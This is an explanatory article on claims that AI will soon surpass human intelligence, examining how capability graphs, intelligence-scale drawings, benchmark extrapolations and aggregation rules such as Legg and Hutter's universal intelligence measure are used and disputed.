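# Will AI surpass human intelligence across domains? How capability graphs are used to argue that it may happen soon

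## What the claim says and how a graph is used to support it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence is a forecast that computer systems will one day do better than people at the kinds of thinking people do. Heads of AI companies, researchers and campaigners against the technology all make this forecast, and many expect it to come true within a few years. Most have in mind large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing, in a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

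People who make the claim often support it with a capability graph, a drawing or chart that shows the ability of AI systems, usually over time and beside a reference line for people. The height of that line is the human baseline, the human score or level that AI systems are compared with. The AI line climbs towards the reference line, and the date when the two lines meet is the crossover point. Many of these graphs use scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

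### Versions of the claim

"Smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans. The least demanding version compares AI with a typical adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a "well-educated adult" and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. AGI is AI about as capable as people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which performs at the level of an average person, from full AGI, which performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or above. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition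 of Intelligence*).

A stronger version of the claim compares AI with the best expert in each field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses this version in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. The businessman Elon Musk speaks of AI "smarter than any human", which leaves unclear whether a system would count if it were a better all-rounder than every living person but worse at chemistry than the best chemist.

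The most demanding version of the claim compares AI with humanity working together. AI at this level is usually called superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Keep the Future Human* uses a stricter definition that requires intellectual feats no collection of humans could perform.

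The claims also differ in how many domains they cover. Amodei's definition covers "most relevant fields", but elsewhere in the same essay he expects AI to be better than humans at "essentially everything". A system that beats the experts in nine fields out of ten meets only the first wording, and whether it has surpassed people is itself disputed. The claim usually excludes physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, and Amodei's powerful AI has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a definition by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind partly because "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude things like walking.

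"Soon" has meant anything from now to two decades away. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

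In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Chris Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). At Davos in January 2026, he gave a date one or two years later, the end of 2026 or 2027 at the latest (NDTV, *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end*, 2026). In the same answer, he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, about four years after it passed any one human.

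Amodei wrote in early 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away or considerably further, but that there was a very strong chance it would arrive within the next few years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June 2026 (*Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Later that year, at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Altman said that AI was already smarter than the best scientists in most cases. He offered no concrete evidence, according to the Bulgarian outlet Dir.bg (*Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*).

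### Why the date matters

The US Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls powerful AI in that time. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports lawmakers' demands for a pause, along with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, that Congress has "maybe a year" left. When AI might surpass human intelligence also affects which kind of policy looks sensible. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes one school of thought that sees AI as a "normal technology" that conventional public policy can handle, and another that expects superintelligence.

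The date affects how much caution is worth to firms. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 despite the competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports. A company that expected the crossover in 2060 would have less reason to accept such delays. Contract money has also depended on the date, because for years Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced the changes in that clause's wording when it appeared to end in late April 2026.

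AI safety researchers want to know how much time they have. MIRI's scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are more hopeful, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they too propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers could loosen these limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say what the first limit should be or who would check it.

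### The graph argument in five steps

Amodei gives the argument in compressed form. He starts from what the field calls scaling laws: as developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that anyone can measure. If this exponential growth continues, he writes, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Written out in full, with a graph to carry it, the argument runs like this:

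1. Choose a quantity that stands for intelligence.
2. Place people on its scale.
3. Plot AI systems on the same scale, by date.
4. Extend the AI line until it reaches the human level.
5. Read the crossing as the moment when AI becomes superior across domains.

An invented example shows what each step assumes. A research group writes a test of 1,000 questions, 100 in each of ten subjects, including law, medicine and accounting. The group chooses the percentage of correct answers as the quantity to measure.

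That choice assumes that the percentage rises and falls with whatever the group means by intelligence. Suppose the group had instead tested AI systems on projects that take a person a week, and measured the percentage each system finished. Four successive systems might then have scored 0, 0, 1 and 2 percent, which would make an almost flat line, even if their scores on the written questions rose steeply.

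Something close to this happened with real models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is low when it gave a high probability to the piece that came next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that the score on Pachocki's graph barely changed between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. Yet the score that Hendrycks and colleagues give models on ten kinds of mental ability more than doubled, from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, which was released between those two models. The post's explanation is that OpenAI's gains in those years came almost entirely from training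 after the pretraining stage, which this perplexity score does not cover. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

Next, the group tests 200 ordinary adults to get a human baseline. They average 60 percent in every subject. Specialists who answer only the questions in their own subject average 90 percent, and a large team with a library and plenty of time gets everything right. The group draws its line at 60 percent, which assumes that one number can represent people and that the claim is about ordinary adults. It also draws the line flat, which assumes that people will do no better on the test in later years, though Altman and Brockman expect human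 abilities to grow.

On the graph, the best AI system of Year 1 scores 20 percent, and the best systems of the next three years score 30, 40 and 50. Joining these points assumes that all four scores measure the same thing under the same conditions. If the Year 4 system used a search engine and would have scored 44 without it, the average gain is 8 points a year instead of 10, and the line reaches 60 in Year 6 instead of Year 5. Perplexity scores may have a similar problem. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. The problem is worse across companies, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

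The fourth step is to extend the line. If the original scores stand and AI keeps gaining 10 points a year, its line reaches the ordinary adults' score in Year 5, the specialists' in Year 8 and the large team's in Year 9. The line can't go any higher because the maximum score is 100 percent, so this test could never show AI to be smarter than humanity working together, however much AI improved.

All of these dates assume that the past rate of gain continues, and four points are not enough to establish that it will. Suppose that from Year 5 onwards each year's gain is half the one before: 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. These gains never total more than 10 points, so the score approaches 60 without reaching it. Both this slowdown and steady growth fit the four known scores perfectly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives real examples from two benchmarks, one in mathematics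 and one in programming. Its charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Stretches that look straight on them are the middle of an S-shaped curve when more of the range is shown. Those charts plot scores against computation rather than time, but a straight stretch is no more reliable a guide when scores are plotted against time. The line could also bend upwards. Amodei thinks that a simple extension probably underestimates the pace, because AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next AI systems.

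Finally, suppose that in Year 5 the new system scores 60 percent overall, as the group forecast. The group announces that AI has reached human intelligence and will surpass it by next year. But the system scored 95 percent in five of the subjects and 25 percent in the other five, while ordinary adults scored 60 percent in all ten.

This unevenness is called jaggedness, which means that an AI system's abilities vary from task to task in a way that does not follow the human pattern. *Scientific American* argues that humans are uneven too, with adaptable reasoning but a skull that limits how much they can store, and that AI looks uneven because people have taken themselves as the standard. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The invented system of Year 5 would pass if judged on its average, but not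 if it had to match people in every subject. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail that stricter test, with the well-educated adult as the standard.

The group's announcement is about intelligence in general, but the test covered only ten subjects. It didn't include tasks such as calming an angry client or running a clinic for a month. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a distinction that the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues make between depth, which is performance on specific tasks, and breadth, which is generality across tasks. The score measures depth on the tasks in the test, and in the fifth step the group assumes that the system has the remaining breadth.

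People also take this step without a graph. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. While other mathematicians were still checking the proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a conclusion about every field. As Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang holds that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from greatly surpassing humanity, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His inference assumes that what AI systems still have to learn outside mathematics is the easier part.

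## Drawings that place animals, people and machines on one line

Several of the best-known pictures of AI overtaking people are not based on measurements. The people who drew them decided by eye where to place a mouse, a human and a machine on a line for intelligence.

### The mouse, the village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often drew such a line in his lectures. He describes three versions of it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. The first is the scale of everyday life, a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second, Yudkowsky's own, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. The third spaces the mouse, the chimpanzee, several grades of human and Einstein evenly. Some academics seem to have this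 scale in mind, according to the researcher Carl Shulman.

Distance on Yudkowsky's line represents difference in brain design. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the differences between them are minor compared with what separates either from a chimpanzee. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias told him that he had understated his point, because mice have those three parts too. But if shared parts put two minds close together, the mouse belongs right beside Einstein, and the list of parts can't justify the wide gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. The essay includes no measurement that would justify it. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right, and neither man had a number to settle the disagreement.

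Yudkowsky has a separate argument for leaving so much room beyond Einstein, which doesn't depend on how close Einstein is to the village idiot. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Much better minds therefore seem possible.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also shows intelligence as a single line, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. He described AI's progress along such a line in a TED talk, which CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, quotes at length. He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot, but would be beyond Ed Witten, a leading physicist, "a few moments later".

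Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, took up the same idea in a two-part essay, *The AI Revolution* (2015). One of his drawings is a staircase of what he calls biological cognitive capacity. In the second part, he writes that a machine two steps above people would exceed them by as much as they exceed chimpanzees. Each step is meant to be a difference in the quality of thought. He argues that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't work out how to assemble a complicated model with tools. This supports putting people above chimpanzees, but not making the steps the same height.

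Urban also drew a curve of intelligence against time that rises slowly past the animals and then very steeply past people. He later added a dot labelled "you are here". The dot turns a sketch of how progress might go into a claim about the level of present-day AI, which nobody can check because the intelligence axis has no unit.

### From a short distance to a short time

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) spells out what people usually infer from Yudkowsky's drawing. It opens by restating Yudkowsky's view that the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. On that view, forecasters who treat the two gaps as about equal will overestimate how long AI will stay within the human range. If all people occupy a short stretch of the line, AI should go from below the least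 able person to above the most able one very quickly.

Yudkowsky's line has no time axis, so this inference needs an assumption about speed. Suppose the mouse is at 0, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 92, and AI takes 45 years to get from 0 to 90. At the same speed, it will get from the village idiot to Einstein in one year. If it slows to a tenth of that speed at 90, it will take ten years.

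The positions on the line depend on what it measures. In his summary of Yudkowsky's view, Alexander lists several possible measures, including the amount of evolutionary work, the number of neurons, visible differences in brain structure and performance on various tasks. These could put the village idiot in very different places, and AI developers don't make progress by growing neurons or repeating evolution. The drawings discussed here don't put a measured quantity on the axis, although some other charts do by comparing computing power with the brain's.

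Urban has a different reason for expecting AI to pass through the human range quickly. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes his description of an AI at the village idiot's level that works on improving its own intelligence. This might bring it to Einstein's level, where the work is easier and the next gain larger. On this account, AI could cross even a very wide human range quickly, so the argument depends on self-improvement and hardly at all on the spacing of the figures.

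Urban imagines an AI that becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human within 90 minutes of reaching one milestone. Intelligence has no unit, so that multiple has no clear meaning. In a commentary on Urban's essay, Muehlhauser quotes the claim and replies that much knowledge and intelligence comes from interacting with the world, which faster computation alone can't supply. He also points out that most experts did not expect such speed. In a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Wait But Why itself reports, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

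### How long AI took to cross the human range

The history of particular skills offers a partial test. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, asked how long the best programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. For each task, it chose a low and a high human milestone and counted the years between programs reaching the first and the second.

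The studies measured performance in different ways. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses players' ratings, which run from 30 kyu for a beginner to at least 9 dan for a professional. AI Impacts looked at which people a program could beat for *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), it used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses fit the picture.

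| Task | Low milestone | High milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, between about 1956 and 1961 | Superhuman, 1994 | More than 33 years, perhaps 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
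| ImageNet pictures | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The longest crossing took about seventeen times as long as the shortest. Part of that spread comes from the choice of milestones. The StarCraft figure stops at strong professionals, and the ImageNet figure compares untrained people with trained ones, a narrower range than from chess beginner to world champion. The end dates also involve judgement. In 1994 the draughts program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts concludes that Chinook was nearly as good as the best player, though its table dates superhuman play from 1994.

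The drawings also imply that AI should spend most of its time below the human range and little time inside it. Image recognition fits this pattern, taking over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. But in draughts and Go, crossing the human range took longer than reaching it. Draughts programs took less than ten years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, then more than three times as long to reach the champion's level. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level, then more than 30 to surpass all human players.

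These results are strong evidence against any general rule that AI passes quickly through the human range at a given skill. They are less relevant to Yudkowsky's original comparison, which was between brains, because Go champions differ from beginners largely in practice and knowledge. Even Einstein would have been a beginner on his first day, so a beginner isn't equivalent to Yudkowsky's village idiot. The game programs were also specialists that human engineers improved by hand, so their history can't show how fast a general system, or one that improved itself, would move through many skills at once.

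The choice of tasks may make the crossings look quicker than is typical. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project that took up AI Impacts' question, quotes it as asking about skills "where machines have surpassed humans". That wording would exclude a skill in which AI reached beginner level decades ago and is still below the experts. The same project found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed the average person. AI Impacts' own list, *Range of human performance*, covers only four games and the diagnosis of an eye disease, and the ImageNet study adds one more task. The studies date from 2020, before the language models that now dominate the debate.

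Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point in a post on X, agreeing that he had underestimated the distance from an AI that seems like a village idiot to one that seems like Einstein, at least partly out of youthful idealism. He added that the time involved was still under 7 percent (about five years) of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Some of his readers think he conceded too much, because they had always taken the drawing to be about the vast space above Einstein, which a slow passage through the human levels doesn't affect.

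### The dispute on LessWrong

In a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, Expertium (2025) asked people to give up these drawings. Expertium had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. Yet the model could program in Python and use dozens of languages. It was also bad at the video game Pokémon, and Expertium added that such a system couldn't order a pizza. No person has this combination of abilities, and no upbringing could produce it. Expertium concluded that humans and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale.

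The objection that intelligence is not a single value is as old as the drawing. A reader on Overcoming Bias raised it then, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* now makes a philosophical case against ranking minds on a line. In the comments on Expertium's post, Raphael Roche extended the objection to animals. He wrote that a chimpanzee would probably choose a better route through the treetops than an athletic man, so even the familiar ranking of humans above chimpanzees fails for some mental skills.

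Other commenters doubted that the word count showed much. Roger Dearnaley explained that a language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that don't correspond neatly to words. He compared the task to asking a person to talk until they have said 269 words beginning with T. Another user, bhauth, objected that "AI" need not mean one system. ChatGPT can't reliably predict what a JavaScript program will do, but with the right software it can run the program and find out.

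The main defence of the graphs was more modest than the drawings. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought they could teach something useful even though people can misread them, but he disliked Urban's "you are here" dot. A user called Afterimage argued that AI could become more intelligent than people while still lacking in a few areas, and that the graph is an effective way to convey that this may happen soon. That argument supports using the graph as an illustration, but the graph provides no evidence that this will happen soon.

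A user called sam b accepted that a single number describes current models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought this would make the single axis work reasonably well. A simple calculation supports the idea. Suppose AI overtakes people in its first skill in some year and in its last skill five years later, and never falls behind again. It then trails in every skill before the first date and leads in every skill after the last, so any weighted average of its leads and deficits must change from negative to positive within those five years. The choice of average would therefore matter little to someone looking at a whole century.

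The drawings can't establish whether the overtaking dates will fall so close together, because that is an empirical question. In AI Impacts' studies, the dates for draughts and Go are 23 years apart, though separate programs were responsible. When asked, Expertium said that even if AI surpassed human abilities broadly in a short time, one dimension would be a poor way to describe the trend. Based on current progress, Expertium expected AI to become superhuman at group theory, a branch of mathematics, while remaining only moderately good at ordering pizza.

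Two of the post's examples soon needed revision. Gemini had already finished Pokémon, so Expertium issued a correction and objected instead to the hundreds of hours and close guidance it had needed. And when sam b gave the 269-word task to o3, an OpenAI model, it succeeded. One success doesn't establish that o3 could do this every time, and Expertium replied that the example was meant to show the sharp edges between what a model can and can't do, not that counting words is difficult. Still, a critic who relies on particular failures has to keep replacing them, so the objection to a single axis lasts longer if it rests on the unevenness of models' abilities, which can persist as each example goes out of date.

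### Larger than a human

Byrnes also recommended a parody that Expertium hadn't read, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). Published on April Fools' Day, it gives seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. The second mocks people who dismiss talk of "human-level" intelligence as meaningless. In it, Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to argue that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that nobody who predicts supersized machines has one particular measure in mind. They conclude that because any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, the prediction is too ill-defined even to be wrong.

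The conclusion is absurd, because a cargo ship is larger than a person. It exceeds a person in height, weight and volume, so any sensible formula for combining them ranks the ship as larger. Something can therefore plainly exceed people in a quantity that is vague and has many dimensions. This means that the many dimensions of intelligence do not make it impossible for AI to surpass humans.

Expertium's claim was narrower, and a footnote in the parody suggests why it still holds. Garfinkel and colleagues concede that some existing systems, such as lamp posts, "appear to exceed human size in narrow dimensions". A lamp post is taller than a person but also thinner, so whether it is larger depends on which dimension the speaker cares about. The models of May 2025 were more like the lamp post than the ship, because they could handle many languages but failed at a word count. Drawing a single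 line for such a machine hides the choice of measure, which affects when the machine passes humans. If a growing machine passed people in height in one year and in weight six years later, observers who cared about different dimensions could disagree by six years about when it became larger than a human, even if they agreed on every measurement.

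## What it means for an uneven system to be more intelligent than people

Calling an uneven AI system more or less intelligent than people requires a rule for weighing its strengths against its weaknesses. Many disputes about whether AI has surpassed humans arise because people use different rules.

### Four criteria

The strictest criterion is dominance, which requires a system to be at least as good as people in every domain and better in at least one. A weighted average is less strict, because a lead in one domain can make up for a deficit in another. Counting the domains in which the system outperforms people ignores how large the leads and deficits are. The capability floor is the system's level in its weakest relevant domain, so its strengths elsewhere don't affect it.

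Suppose researchers test an AI system in mathematics, programming, biology, law and long-term planning. They report its scores in human standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average, with the average adult at 0 in every domain. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a system at +3 does better than about 999 people in 1,000, and a system at -2 does worse than about 98 in 100. The first system scores +3 in mathematics and programming, +2 in biology, +1 in law and -2 in planning, while a second scores +1 in all five domains.

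| Criterion | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance over the average adult | Fails | Passes |
| Average, all domains weighted equally | +1.4 | +1 |
| Domains won against the average adult | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Capability floor | -2 | +1 |

The uneven system has the higher average score and beats the even one in three of the five domains. But only the even system matches or beats the average adult in every domain, and a firm that needed a competent planner would choose it.

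The uneven system's lead over the average adult doesn't depend on equal weights. The other four domains average +2.25, so if planning has a weight of w and they share the rest equally, the overall average is 2.25 × (1 - w) - 2w. The system stays ahead for any w below about 0.53. The average adult comes out ahead only if planning counts for more than the other four domains combined.

That can happen unintentionally, because any list of domains implies a choice of weights, even when none are stated. If the researchers divide planning into five domains and the system is at -2 in each, it beats people in only four domains out of nine, and its equally weighted average falls to about -0.1 because planning now has 56 percent of the weight.

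A system that dominates, meaning it is ahead in every domain, is ahead on any average that gives each domain some weight. A system that trails in even one domain will lose on an average that puts nearly all the weight there. But hardly anyone is ahead of another person in every domain. If abilities in 20 domains were unrelated, only about one adult in a million would be above average in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but most experts would still not be above average in all 20.

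A floor set at the average adult's level is almost the same test as dominance. The two tests differ when the system is compared with a real person, whose abilities are uneven. Someone at +1 in planning and -2.5 in mathematics has a lower floor than the uneven system, but the system doesn't dominate that person because it is worse at planning.

All these results also depend on which people the system is compared with. Against a panel of specialists who each score +3 in their own field, the uneven system ties in mathematics and programming and loses in every other field.

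### One score for every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of domains by including every task that a computer could simulate. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing.

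One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. A player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and guess differently, and so collect more than a player who always guesses one head.

Legg and Hutter's score adds up an agent's results in all such environments:

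Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that apply Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

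The score allows for uneven abilities because it is a weighted sum. If the most an agent can score in any environment is 1, then failing completely in a 10-bit environment lowers its total by at most 1/1,024, and it can make up the loss in other environments. A realistic simulation of a law office would need a very long program, so it would carry almost no weight. An agent could therefore score higher than people even if it were very bad at legal work.

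Nobody can plot this score on a capability graph, because it can't be computed exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that no computer program can work out K for every environment. The measure is still useful for considering whether a single scale could be free of arbitrary choices, and the main objection to it is that even this scale depends on them.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose language the program is written in. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits. That is harmless for many purposes, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose environment A takes 10 bits on one machine and 30 on another, while environment B takes 30 on the first and 10 on the second. A then counts about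 a million times as much as B on the first machine and about a millionth as much on the second. If one agent excels only in A, another excels only in B, and they perform equally everywhere else, changing the machine reverses their ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" and show how much its scores can depend on the reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score when the reference machine is the one it was built around. Leike and Hutter proved that on a different machine AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any computable policy for choosing actions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts enormous weight on an environment where an agent gets no further reward once it departs from one chosen policy.

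According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested using a rule to pick the machine, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. That would settle the ranking, but preferring small machines is itself a choice, and Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that they saw no answer yet to the question of which machine to use.

They also proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. Even an agent that presses the same button forever isn't dominated by the most capable AI imaginable, because some environment rewards exactly that behaviour. Dominance therefore makes sense only for a limited list of domains, like the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and people have to decide which domains interest them.

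Counting wins instead of adding rewards doesn't remove the choice either. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats two agents as candidates in an election where each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. With infinitely many voters, a simple majority has no clear meaning, so he uses ultrafilters, which specify which groups of voters are large enough to win. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method because it is easier to prove things about than Legg and Hutter's sum. But there are many ultrafilters, so the method gives a family of rankings rather than a single one.

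### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that every attempt to measure intelligence on a single scale will run into the same difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because goals and environments are many and varied, Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions.

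Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask the reader to imagine an assessor who sorts mental tasks into types, weights the types, scores a system on each and combines the results into one number, such as 3.56. The assessor can even add a penalty that lowers the total if the system is incompetent at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be another scoring model, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

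If a single ability underlay all the others, assessors could be right or wrong about whether a system is more intelligent than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several more specific abilities. For instance, seeing where things are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles, and leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought. Good results on IQ tests may go with broader abilities in people, but that link need not hold for other kinds of systems.

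They also don't think that people are a neutral standard. A human can achieve almost nothing in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. Judging a language model by how it performs in a desert without electricity would be like judging a person's echolocation by a dolphin's standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point.

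The choice of weights matters more when the contest is close. An assessor who gives planning 20 percent of the weight scores the uneven system in the earlier example at +1.4, while one who gives it 60 percent scores the system at -0.3. If the system improved from -2 to -0.5 in planning and stayed the same elsewhere, it would lead unless planning got more than about 82 percent of the weight. Few plausible schemes would weight planning that heavily, though they would still disagree about the size of the lead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a precise crossover point than to the claim that AI could one day be well ahead. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and artificial minds work differently, but whether AI will overcome its weaknesses is an empirical question.

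Their argument builds on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman at some things and well below people at others. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the label "savant" when applied to humans.) Schneider puts today's chatbots in this group and contrasts them with what she calls strict AGI, a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, they would have to "dumb down" its strong areas before it could match that description. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to go through a humanlike stage before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

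Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure doesn't by itself disprove a high level of general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish broad ability.

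How much an isolated failure matters depends on the criterion. One clear, repeatable failure disproves dominance across all tasks, however odd it looks. Amodei's forecast that AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" comes close to a claim of dominance, so critics who collect odd failures can fairly argue that it hasn't come true yet. But those failures aren't a good argument against the weaker claim that current models are highly intelligent in general.

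### The claim that AI is already there

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, made roughly that weaker claim. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had earlier declared that the key property of generality "has already been achieved".

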